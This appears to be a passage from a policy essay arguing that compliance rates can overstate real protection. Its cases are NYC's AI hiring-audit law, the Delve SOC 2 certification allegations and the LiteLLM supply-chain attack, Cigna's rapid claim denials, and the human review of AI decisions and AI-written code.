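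Local Law 144 sets no failing score, so the employer in the example can publish the 0.70, keep using the software and comply fully with the law. According to the department's guide, the law requires no specific action in response to an audit's results, though federal, state and city laws against discrimination still apply.

### Eighteen audits among 391 employers

In the autumn of 2023, a few months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues trained 155 Cornell University students to look for these audits as a job seeker would. The students spent up to half an hour on each of 391 employers, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The students and researchers found audits from 18 employers and notices about covered tools from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted audits and 12 had posted notices.

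The sample leaned towards firms that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shop or warehouse jobs. The students did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that an employer emails afterwards. They also found the search frustrating, clicking through an average of 17 pages to look for a notice and 19 to look for an audit. Only 31% of the documents they took for possible audits were audits. Applicants without the students' hour of training would presumably do worse.

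Wright and colleagues do not call the five per cent figure a compliance rate, because an employer with no audit on its website is not necessarily breaking the law. It may use no hiring software, have concluded that the law does not cover its software, or have put the audit on a page that is hard to find. They call this situation "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that comply, but they cannot tell whether the others are breaking the law or have no duty under it.

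Of the 267 employers with New York jobs, 14 posted audits. The compliance rate is 5% if all 267 used covered tools, 14% if 100 did, and 100% if only those 14 did. Surveys suggest that hiring software is common, so a rate of 100% is hard to believe, but they don't show how many employers give the software enough weight for the law to apply. The count of 14 is also uncertain, because one employer posted its audit with a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered.

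### Employers who decide they are not covered

Deciding whether the law covers them is "essentially left up to companies," according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. Of the 26 employers that answered follow-up questions from Wright and colleagues, 23 said that it didn't apply to them. Some were surely right, but the answer depends on how an employer uses a tool, which outsiders cannot see. Two employers can buy identical software, and only the one that treats the score as its most important criterion needs an audit.

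Suppose 100 employers screen applicants with the same software, all give its score the most weight, and 20 post audits. The compliance rate is 20%. If 60 of the others then declare that the score counts no more than the interview, the law no longer covers them, and the rate rises to 20 of 40, or 50%, without another audit. Raising a compute threshold can increase a compliance rate in the same way, but the government makes that change. Under the hiring law, employers can shrink the denominator themselves, and those with the worst tools have the most reason to do so.

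Some of the 60 might give the score less weight, which would limit whatever harm the tool does. Others might change only the description of their process. This resembles relabelling, except that the employer picks a name that escapes the requirement instead of one that satisfies it. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs, which is a real change in conduct. It is unclear whether applicants gained, because the law does not require employers to measure the bias of the human reviewers who replace a tool.

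### Employers who keep a bad audit private

Publishing a low ratio could expose an employer to a federal enforcement action or a private discrimination suit. Wright and colleagues think either could cost much more than the penalty for violating Local Law 144, which at $1,500 a day is at most $547,500 for a year of continuous violation. A lawyer might reasonably advise a client with a ratio of 0.70 not to publish the audit.

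The published audits are consistent with employers following that advice. Nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, break the four-fifths rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down an audit that had reported ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though possibly because it had stopped using the tool.

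None of this proves that employers are hiding bad results. Auditors reported impressions, not counts, and software makers have a strong incentive to tune their products to stay above 0.8, which would also produce good-looking reports. But selective posting could greatly distort the public record. If 50 of 100 audits contained a ratio below 0.8, and employers posted every clean audit but only one in ten of the others, the public would see 55 audits, five of them with a low ratio. A reader would conclude that 9% of tools had a low ratio, when the true share was 50%.

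Withholding a required audit is clearly non-compliance, and a regulator with access to company records could stop it, though the department may not have been checking.

### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of how the department had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The review concluded that enforcement was "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's briefing *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same material and found at least 17 potential cases.

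Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results. Their firm sells such audits, so it has an interest in employers taking enforcement seriously. Several of the potential violations may belong to one company. The department counted 31 of the 32 companies, or 97%, as compliant. If each of the 17 belonged to a different company and all were actual violations, 15 of the 32, or 47%, would have been compliant.

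Both figures describe 32 employers drawn from lists that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of employers with published audits. The group therefore could not include an employer that used a covered tool and published nothing. The department had checked the companies that came forward, and it seems to have checked mainly that an audit existed. According to the Comptroller's staff, it had made little use of its formal investigation procedures or of the technical experts available elsewhere in city government.

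The department relied on complaints to lead it to the other employers. But 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department, and an operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer. Job seekers also have little way of knowing that software covered by the law screened their applications. The department received very few complaints and had not looked into why.

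In its reply, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, though its sources of evidence were unlikely to reveal any. It cited limited resources and accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and another in part, promising better complaint handling, closer reviews of the audits and checks that employers renew them every year. It declined to study why complaints were so few or to set up a process for finding violations without them, and it would not commit to investigating all the potential violations. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively. The Comptroller's staff concluded that the department had this power but rarely used it.

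More inspection would help with missing and defective audits, but not with a properly conducted audit that shows a bad ratio. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page invites the public to report employers that skipped the audit, failed to post a summary or gave no notice. Claims of discrimination go to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

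### Enforcement and rules in 2026

The department now has more staff and a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026), a November survey by the law firm WilmerHale, describes a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists, and a policy statement warning businesses about algorithms that harm consumers or workers. The survey lists Local Law 144 among the laws the department can use, but the big cases it describes are about other issues, most notably a $131.5 million settlement with DoorDash over delivery workers' pay. No penalty under Local Law 144 seems to have become public in 2026.

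The definition of a covered tool appears to be unchanged too. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026), which covers the year from July 2026, includes no plans for hiring software. The agenda is not binding, and in October the department proposed a rule on customer-service chatbots that was not on it. Hoodline (2026) reported in May on a City Council bill to create an office inside the department that would take complaints about AI in hiring, housing and credit. The office might fix the complaint system, but employers would still decide whether the law covers them.

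### The case for the law

Employment discrimination is hard to prove, and a published impact ratio gives a claimant somewhere to start. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the federal laws against employment discrimination, would normally learn how a company's screening software treats different groups only after somebody complained. On this view, the law is meant to make the ratio public so that people can act on it under other laws, and it hardly matters that the department counts a posted audit with a ratio of 0.70 as compliance.

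This is partly right, but employers are reluctant to publish the ratio because claimants can use it against them. Wright and colleagues point out that no federal body has offered a safe harbour, a promise that regulators will not use a published audit against the company that posted it. Such a promise would probably lead more companies to publish audits but make each audit less useful to the people it describes. When a law relies on disclosure to support lawsuits, some employers will not disclose unless the law is strictly enforced, and New York has so far done little to enforce its law.

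The other defence is that the law creates a habit of auditing. Wright and colleagues criticise the law but accept this defence in part. Within a month of the start of enforcement, they had found 19 audit reports, five of them from software makers that had no duty to publish. They think the law is most likely to change the industry by making employers measure what their tools do and ask whether they need them. A compliance rate would miss this benefit, since an employer that measured what its tool did and then dropped it would never post an audit.

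### What is known about hiring itself

Wright and colleagues argue that the law should be judged by whether hiring discrimination decreases where employers use these tools, and that nobody can currently know this. The city has no central collection of audits, so researchers cannot easily follow a company's ratios from year to year. The published audits come from employers that chose to publish. An impact ratio compares how often a tool selects people from different groups at one stage of hiring. It does not show whether those people were equally qualified, who got the job, or whether a human recruiter would have treated them any better.

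Many large employers use the same software to recruit for New York and for other cities, but the law covers only the New York jobs. A better study could compare the two sets of applicants before and after July 2023. This would come much closer to measuring the law's effect than any count of posted audits, though it would need records that only the employers hold. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) calls for a study and a published report on how algorithmic tools, including those under Local Law 144, affect employees. A study limited to employees would leave out the applicants whom the software had rejected.

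## Security certificates that business buyers demand

New York's hiring law leaves employers to decide whether they need an audit. A software company that wants to sell to a bank or a hospital chain rarely has that choice, because the customer's purchasing department asks for proof of security before anyone signs. No statute requires the proof, but the purchase condition is still an input mandate because the supplier meets it by holding a document. The buyer's compliance rate is the share of its suppliers that have the document on file.

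### What the two documents attest

The usual American document is the SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report. A firm of certified public accountants issues it, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). It covers a company's controls, which are safeguards such as two-step login or regular reviews of who has access to what. In a Type I report, the accountants give an opinion on the design of the controls on a single date. In a Type II report, they also test whether the controls worked over a period of months. Jeff Brown, a security specialist quoted in IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), points out that a Type II report "was never meant to be a security guarantee", since it covers a chosen set of controls for a limited time.

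ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certification body audits whether the company has a working system for listing risks, choosing safeguards, making somebody responsible for each and reviewing the results. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit every year. An auditor can issue the certificate without comparing the company's breaches with anyone else's.

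The supplier pays for both. Eric Ratcliffe, whose firm performs these audits, says on *We Get Privacy*, a podcast from the law firm Jackson Lewis, that SOC reporting goes back almost 30 years and has grown very fast in the last three or four. He thinks any vendor that handles customers' data needs a SOC report. His own firm hires a competitor to audit it every year.

Large customers have good reason to insist on certificates. A company with 2,000 suppliers can't send engineers to inspect them all, and a supplier with 200 customers can't host 200 inspections. A single audit that every customer accepts saves nearly all of that work, if it is about as good as the inspections it replaces.

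### The allegations against Delve

Delve, a start-up that sells software for getting through these audits, promised to make companies compliant in days instead of months. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* put its value at $300 million. In late December 2025, someone emailed several hundred Delve customers to warn them that a company spreadsheet linking to their confidential draft audit reports had been open to the public. The email also claimed that Delve was writing the auditors' reports itself. The chief executive, Karun Kaushik, confirmed the exposure but denied that claim.

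In March 2026 an anonymous author published the fuller case against Delve. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, claims to work for one of the affected customers and to have compared notes with users at others. In a proper SOC 2 report, the audited company describes its systems and lists its controls, while the auditor designs the tests, carries them out and writes the conclusions. DeepDelver's central allegation is that Delve wrote the auditor's part in advance and used the same text for every customer.

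The leaked files included 494 draft SOC 2 reports. In 493 of them, the section where each company is supposed to describe its own safeguards contained the same sentence about security software. The 259 Type II drafts had identical test procedures and results. In each, the auditor was unable to test four controls because the company had supposedly had no security incidents, cyber incidents, significant changes in staff roles or departing customers during the period. The sentence about security incidents was missing the same word in all 259 drafts. If each company had a 95% chance of keeping all its customers for three months, independently of the others, the chance that all 259 did so would be about two in a million.

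Some drafts contained the auditor's verdict before the customer had supplied a description of its business. A spreadsheet row containing little but the letter "g" also produced a draft that included an auditor's report. DeepDelver also alleges that Delve offered ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place and marked training and laptop checks as complete for employees who had done neither.

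DeepDelver estimates that more than 99% of Delve's customers over six months went to one of two audit firms, Accorp and Gradient, which allegedly signed whatever Delve sent them. Accorp has publicly denied any affiliation with Delve, according to the blog Development Corporate.

In *Response to Misleading Claims*, Delve rejects the accusations, saying that it issues no reports, that licensed auditors independently test the controls before issuing the final version, and that customers may choose their own auditor. It attributes the overlapping text to templates and to the fixed sets of controls that most such platforms offer, and describes the board minutes as a starting point for customers to edit. Four days later, Delve offered customers free re-audits by other firms, free penetration tests (in which a specialist tries to break in), and letters from auditors that customers could show their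 own clients.

In a later statement by the founders, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik apologised to customers and conceded that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve had dropped audit firms that did not meet its standards and halted any automation that touched the auditors' work. Kaushik also blamed a targeted cyberattack, in which somebody bought the product under false pretences, took internal data and used it for a smear campaign.

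The dispute is over whether auditors tested the controls and rewrote the draft results before signing, since shared templates prove little if they did. DeepDelver compared the draft for a company called Ziina with its final report and found no difference except a digital signature, and claims that the same is true of the other companies in the spreadsheet. Neither of Delve's replies addresses that comparison. How the drafts leaked may matter in court, but it doesn't affect the comparison.

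Even if Delve's explanation is right and honest auditors tested every company against the same fixed list, a buyer who read two suppliers' reports would learn almost nothing about how their security differed. The buyers' compliance figures would be accurate, but this would still be metric inflation, without any fraud. DeepDelver's account is that there was fraud as well, but the purchasing department's file would look the same in both cases.

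No court or regulator seems to have published a finding on the allegations. The closest the profession has come to a response is *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, in the Journal of Accountancy. In it Carl Mayes, an AICPA vice president, warns, without naming Delve, that some firms are "leaning too heavily on third-party SOC platforms" and neglecting their own judgment. The AICPA's Peer Review Board has been watching firms that produce SOC 2 reports in high volume.

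Three Delve customers, Lovable, Wispr Flow and 11x, announced that they were moving to rival platforms, according to Inc. Delve and the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, an early backer, have "parted ways", according to Delve's chief operating officer, quoted in TechDaily's *Controversy Surrounds Compliance Startup Delve*. Other customers defended their own security. Scape's *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) insists that the company's controls exist independently of Delve. That may well be true, because a company can be secure even if its compliance report is worthless.

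### LiteLLM

LiteLLM is software that gives developers one interface to more than 100 AI models. Its website advertised SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001 certification, and Delve had handled the certification work, according to a TechCrunch story cited by TechInformed. On 24 March 2026, five days after DeepDelver's post, two LiteLLM releases went out with code that stole passwords.

LiteLLM says the attack came through Trivy, a security tool that scans software for vulnerabilities. On 19 March, attackers had used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of Trivy. LiteLLM ran the scanner automatically whenever it built a new release, without pinning it to a version known to be safe. The credentials for publishing LiteLLM were in the same environment, where a malicious scanner could read them. The two malicious LiteLLM releases then appeared on PyPI, the public index for Python packages,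 and collected cloud credentials, server keys and database passwords from the machines that installed them.

PyPI quarantined the releases after about 40 minutes. A researcher whose firm reported the problem says the malicious code was discovered because a bug in it crashed a machine. A week later, developers were downloading LiteLLM about 3.5 million times a day. At that rate, there would be nearly 100,000 downloads in 40 minutes, though many would have been of older versions.

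The case does not prove that the certificates were fake or that a real audit would have prevented the theft. Companies with genuine certificates can still be attacked, and nobody has shown that LiteLLM's auditors skipped a test that would have exposed the weakness. Since a company supplies its own list of controls, an honest auditor could have issued a clean report that never mentioned pinned versions, though a stricter one might have raised the issue under SOC 2's criterion on managing vendors. Trivy's maintainer described the hijacking of its scanner as part of a broader attack, so other victims may have had excellent auditors.

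The case does show that LiteLLM's customers could learn little from the certificates about the release process that failed. Testing whether certification prevents breaches would require comparing breach rates for certified and uncertified companies. The comparison would also have to account for the possibility that careful companies may seek certification earlier, as with the volunteers in the AI testing example.

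LiteLLM paused its releases, replaced the exposed credentials, changed parts of its release process and hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate. It also announced that it would seek both certificates again, through Vanta, with new independent auditors. The changes to the release process directly address the route the attackers took, while recertification mainly restores the documents that customers ask for.

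### Why the cheapest issuer tends to win

In a 1970 paper on used cars, the economist George Akerlof explained how hidden quality can ruin a market. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one offer a price based on average quality. Owners of good cars find that price too low and withdraw, which lowers the average quality and then the price, until mostly bad cars remain.

The argument also applies to certificates, except that the supplier who pays for the audit may know how careful it was, while the customer who relies on it doesn't. In this invented example, a careful audit costs $20,000 and a cursory one costs $2,000. A customer would pay $30,000 extra for a contract with a carefully audited supplier, which lowers the customer's risk, and nothing extra for a cursory audit. The customer can't tell the two apart, so it pays every certified supplier an extra $30,000 multiplied by the share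 of audits it believes are careful.

| Share of careful audits | Extra payment per contract | Supplier's gain from a careful audit | Supplier's gain from a perfunctory audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $30,000 | $10,000 | $28,000 |
| 50% | $15,000 | −$5,000 | $13,000 |
| 0% | $0 | −$20,000 | −$2,000 |

In every row, the supplier is $18,000 better off with a perfunctory audit than with a careful one. Suppliers therefore switch to perfunctory audits, and once fewer than two-thirds of audits are careful, a careful audit costs a supplier more than it brings in. Careful auditors must cut their testing or lose their clients.

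In Akerlof's market, the decline ends in the bottom row, where even a $2,000 certificate isn't worth buying and trade stops. Trade continues when customers make a certificate a condition of purchase. If a contract brings in a profit of $50,000 and the customer won't sign without a certificate, every supplier still buys the cheap kind. The customer's compliance rate stays at 100% while the certificate carries no information about security.

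The prices that DeepDelver reports fit this model, but they are weak evidence. Delve first asked the author's company for $15,000, then dropped to $6,000 when the company mentioned a competitor, and added an ISO 27001 certificate and a penetration test. Software sellers often discount heavily, so the drop alone means little. It is more telling that a director of one of the audit firms allegedly offered to take care of both audits for less than $2,000, which would pay for under 20 hours of work at $100 an hour. DeepDelver did not publish the messages.

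Auditors also have a stronger incentive to pass a client when the client pays them. In an account of its process published after the first accusations, Delve assured customers that auditors "do not work for Delve. They work for you." It warned that companies which go into audits unprepared "miss their deal deadlines", and it advertised a client that had won $500,000 in contracts, the kind of customer for which a certificate is a sales expense.

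Some buyers do read the reports. DeepDelver writes that quite a few large customers never opened theirs, but that others asked for the penetration test, which did not exist, and that the author's company lost several deals as a result. Wolf & Company's *The Hidden Risks of Low-Cost SOC Audits* claims that customers now check an auditor's licence and reject reports made from templates, though Wolf & Company is an audit firm with an interest in the matter. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, written by lawyers, says that the alleged practices are probably not the norm, but that nobody can tell how widespread they are. It suggests that a buyer should be curious when hundreds of organisations all report zero incidents. But a buyer with one Delve report could not have seen that pattern, which became visible only when 259 reports leaked together.

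Professional oversight is a slow remedy. Firms in the AICPA's peer review programme have their work examined by another firm every three years, according to its *Peer Review Summary* (2025). The Delaware Division of Professional Regulation says a new firm's first review is usually due 18 months after it enrols. A firm that signed five reports a week would have issued almost 400 by then. Peer reviewers do have guidance on what to look for. Maner Costerisan's *Completing Peer Review Engagement Profiles* warns that start-up managers often lack security expertise, and that consultants working for the software provider end up making risk decisions for them.

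The AICPA is also rewriting its rules. In October 2026 it opened a consultation on the criteria that auditors apply (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). In November it opened another on how companies describe their systems (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*), which is the part of the report where the leaked drafts shared their stock sentence. Better criteria will help if auditors have been testing the wrong things, but they won't help much where auditors test nothing.

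Most of the direct burden falls on suppliers, in staff time as well as fees. At DeepDelver's company, each employee spent about two hours on certification, divided equally between a laptop check, a background check, a performance review and a set of training videos with quizzes. For a firm of 100 people, that comes to 200 hours, and only the 50 spent on laptops changed a technical safeguard. A small company could have used some of that time to fix its release process. If the certificates don't reflect real security, the greatest harm falls on the people whose data the supplier holds, who for several of Delve's customers include patients.

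### The same purchase conditions for AI

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the AI counterpart of ISO 27001. To earn the certificate, an organisation must have a management system for AI, with procedures for assessing risks, assigning responsibility and reviewing results. The standard sets no maximum failure rate for a model, so two companies could both hold the certificate even if one's system made ten times as many dangerous mistakes as the other's.

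Firms that sell security certificates also sell certification under ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. AARC-360 (2026), an American accounting firm, lists it alongside SOC examinations and ISO 27001 certification in a press release about passing its latest peer review. If business customers start to demand ISO/IEC 42001 as they demand SOC 2, the supplier will again choose and pay the auditor, and the customer will again find it hard to judge the work. Government registration of AI auditors could keep out unqualified firms, but it would not give purchasing departments a reason to read the reports.

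One new scheme may have better incentives. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company announced a certification for AI systems and agents, which they call the first comprehensive independent review of the business risk. An underwriter that insures the systems it certifies loses money when they fail, so it has a reason to make the audit work. That reason disappears if the insurer and the certifier are different companies, or if the policy excludes the most important failures.

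The US government, a very large buyer of AI, also relies on documents in its purchase conditions. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued new rules for how agencies buy AI. A December memorandum on large language models, M-26-04, gave agencies until March 2026 to add its requirements to their purchasing procedures. Agencies must at least obtain the vendor's acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card (a summary of what the product is and how it performs), guidance for users, and a way for users to report bad output.

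The memorandum's stated aim is truthful and ideologically neutral output. A vendor can supply all four items without changing its model, and the largest developers already published most of them. An agency could therefore report that nearly every vendor complied in the first month, though the rule had added little. The documents are still somewhat useful because a buyer can check a model card against its own tests and hold a vendor to what it wrote. The reporting channel is the most promising of the four because it produces evidence after the sale, if the agency counts the complaints.

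### When somebody checks the score

Defence contracting provides a rare comparison between the score a supplier reports and the score an outsider finds. Contractors that handle sensitive information must grade themselves against 110 security requirements, on a scale from −203 to 110, and submit the score to the Pentagon. According to the US Justice Department, the contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired told it that the correct score was −142. MORSECORP did not correct its score until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it, and in 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle the case.

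MORSECORP's gap of 246 points on a 313-point scale is probably far larger than average, because it came to light through a legal case. Reliably estimating the average gap would require inspecting contractors chosen at random. In November 2025 the Pentagon began phasing in a certification programme under which outside assessors will check many contractors. The programme could supply the data if it kept both each company's own score and the assessor's. The contractors will choose and pay those assessors too, so the Pentagon would need to re-inspect a sample itself.

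## Human review of AI decisions

A Pentagon assessor can check a contractor's score by inspecting the same 110 requirements again. Checking a person's review of an AI system's decisions is harder, because the review often leaves no record except a signature or a click. The input these rules require is a human reviewer, and the obvious compliance metric is the share of decisions that a person has reviewed. A doctor's review counts the same under that metric whether the doctor studied the file for ten minutes or signed without opening it.

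### What Europe and Colorado require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires companies that develop high-risk systems, which include software for hiring, lending and border control, to design them so that people can effectively oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on what a machine recommends.

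Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require anyone to review each decision, except in remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. There, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the user acts on it, though EU or national law can lift that duty for police, border and asylum authorities. For other high-risk systems, much depends on how regulators interpret the requirement that people can "effectively" oversee them. A developer could argue that an override button, a manual and a warning about automation bias are enough. A stricter regulator might ask whether overseers use the button when they should.

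The AI Act's warning about automation bias is hard to enforce. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a 2025 legal paper, argues that the Act focuses on developers and so does not adequately address system design and context of use, which both contribute to the bias. An inspector can check that the manual mentions automation bias, but the developer does not decide how many files a caseworker must review.

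These duties have not started yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk deadlines, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The deadline is now 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into other products, according to Provimedia's *AI Literacy under Article 4 of the EU AI Act* (2026).

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which the governor signed in May, comes closer to defining a real review. It covers software that materially influences decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care and similar matters. Someone who receives an adverse decision can ask for "meaningful human review" by a person who is trained for the task and has the authority to change the decision. The reviewer must consider the relevant primary evidence that is available, must have enough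 information to understand the main factors behind the output, and may not default to that output.

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a pending lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Only the attorney general can enforce it. Until 2030, the attorney general must first give a company 60 days to fix a violation if a fix is possible, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

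The good definition applies to few decisions, though, because a review happens only on request and only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Suppose an insurer denies 10,000 claims, 500 people ask for a review, and all 500 get a careful one. The insurer's compliance rate is 100%, even if no person looked at the other 9,500 denials. If it then decides that reviewing claims below $500 is not commercially reasonable, and 300 of the 500 requests concern such claims, it can review only the remaining 200 and still report 100%. The attorney general must write rules on this part of the law by January 2027 and could limit such exclusions.

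### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Many US states already require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, handled this step. Its PxDx system checks whether the patient's diagnosis is one for which Cigna accepts the test or treatment on the claim. If it is not, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, for denial. Former employees said that directors signed these denials in batches without seeing any patient records. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took about ten seconds.

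Over two months in 2022, according to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A single director rejected 121,000 of the claims, which would have taken about 40 hours at the average speed. At five minutes per claim, the 300,000 denials would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 75 doctors working full time for the two months. A regulator measuring the share of medical denials signed by a doctor would have found 100% in either case.

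The speed also changed which claims Cigna refused. A medical denial used to cost a few hundred dollars to process, because a nurse screened the claim and a doctor then reviewed it, so it made more sense to pay for a cheap test than to deny it. The duty to review in effect protected patients with small claims. Once PxDx had cut the cost of a review to almost nothing, Cigna could save money by refusing claims it had previously paid. In 2014 it added a test for nerve damage to the list, after its officials estimated that Cigna would turn down more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been covering and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim.

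Cigna calls the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denies that PxDx lets its doctors reject claims without examining them. It says the system speeds up payment for routine tests and that, because the review comes after treatment, nobody loses care. In a statement quoted in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025), the company adds that most patients pay nothing extra after a denial and that PxDx uses neither AI nor an algorithm. Alan Muney, the doctor whose team developed the system, told ProPublica that it cheaply identified claims Cigna had a right to deny.

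Muney may be right about many of the denials. The documents show how fast the doctors signed the 300,000 denials but not how many were wrong. A slower review doesn't guarantee a better decision either. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed after Cigna refused to pay for a $350 test that had shown he lacked vitamin D. A second Cigna doctor looked at his case and upheld the denial because his records contained no earlier evidence of a deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test.

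Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd dismissed their claims for unpaid benefits because, as Courthouse News reported, they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. Cigna also showed that PxDx had not denied the claims of three of the plaintiffs. But Drozd let a claim for breach of fiduciary duty continue. The plan required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors' control over PxDx met that requirement. Drozd rejected this reading of the plan, under which an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

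At that stage a judge decides only whether the alleged conduct would break the law, so the ruling does not establish what Cigna's doctors did. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied breaking the law and denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". In a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, the two sides proposed that the patients argue for class-action status by 29 October 2026 and that Cigna reply by 11 January 2027. A parallel class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

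### Whether reviewers catch errors

According to ProPublica, Cigna's reviewers had no chance to find an error, but people may also miss errors when they do look. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies and argues that people are often unable to do the oversight these policies assign to them, so the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable without fixing them. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economics institute in Germany, similarly says that too many people treat human oversight "as a panacea".

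*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports an experiment that supports Green. In it, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored about 73% on diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for the others. All the doctors had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, were free to ignore the recommendations, and had just completed 20 hours of training in how to use and question AI.

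The study was small and used written cases rather than real patients, and a loss of 12 points is far from blind obedience. But it is hard to attribute the result to haste or ignorance, the two causes that rules on human review usually try to remove. Green proposes moving the burden to the institution. An agency that wants to use an algorithm would have to justify it and produce evidence that people can oversee it as planned, and a democratic body would have to approve the plan.

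### The EU's duty to train staff

The AI Act also contains an input mandate for the people who use AI. Article 4 originally required developers and users of AI systems to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a "sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff, as quoted by DATUREX, a German data-protection consultancy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the legal text of the Digital Omnibus, replaced this in July 2026. Companies must now take measures "to support the development of" AI literacy, but need not guarantee any specific level of it in any individual.

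The old wording at least mentioned a result, though it did not define "sufficient" or require anyone to test for it. Under the new wording, a company that offers a course has a strong case that it has complied, whatever its staff learn. A compliance rate calculated before and after July 2026 would probably have risen because of the edit. Lawmakers made the change because they thought the stricter duty did not suit every kind of company and burdened small ones most.

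The change may reduce safety only a little. Compulsory courses had little measurable effect on whether people clicked on phishing emails in California, and the doctors in Pakistan were still misled by wrong advice after 20 hours of instruction. The Pakistan experiment did not include untrained doctors, so the course may have helped somewhat. The European Commission must now publish practical examples of how to comply, and the board of national AI regulators must recommend common objectives. Those objectives could restore some of what the article lost if they describe what staff should be able to do, such as spotting a wrong recommendation in their own work.

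### Code and AI agents

Software teams also use human review, in which a second programmer checks a change before it goes into the product. In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation on Software Quality*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) studied three large open-source projects. They measured coverage, the share of changes that somebody reviewed, and participation, how actively reviewers engaged with the changes. Coverage is the compliance rate, but low participation was associated with more defects after release, up to five extra per component compared with up to two for low coverage.

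AI makes it harder to maintain participation in code review, because it produces code faster than companies hire reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studies this problem by following a company over time under a "2x" mandate. If a team's reviewers have 100 hours a week for 200 changes, they can spend 30 minutes on each. If AI doubles the number of changes and the company hires no more reviewers, they have only 15 minutes per change, but coverage can stay at 100%.

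*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (October 2026) summarises some of the early evidence from public code repositories, which is mixed. It reports that Duma and colleagues found that many AI-written changes receive no review, that automated agents do a substantial part of the reviewing that happens, and that people often steer the agent instead of checking its code independently. Zhong and colleagues analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-written code than on human-written code. The extra rounds could mean that reviewers take more care with AI code or that the code needs more correction, and the figure doesn't cover changes that nobody reviewed. A rule that requires review would have to state whether a review by another AI counts, or teams could meet it by relabelling an automatic check.

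AI agents, which run commands and edit files on a user's behalf, multiply the number of decisions again. Many ask for permission before a step that could do damage. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 93% of these requests, and that this leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

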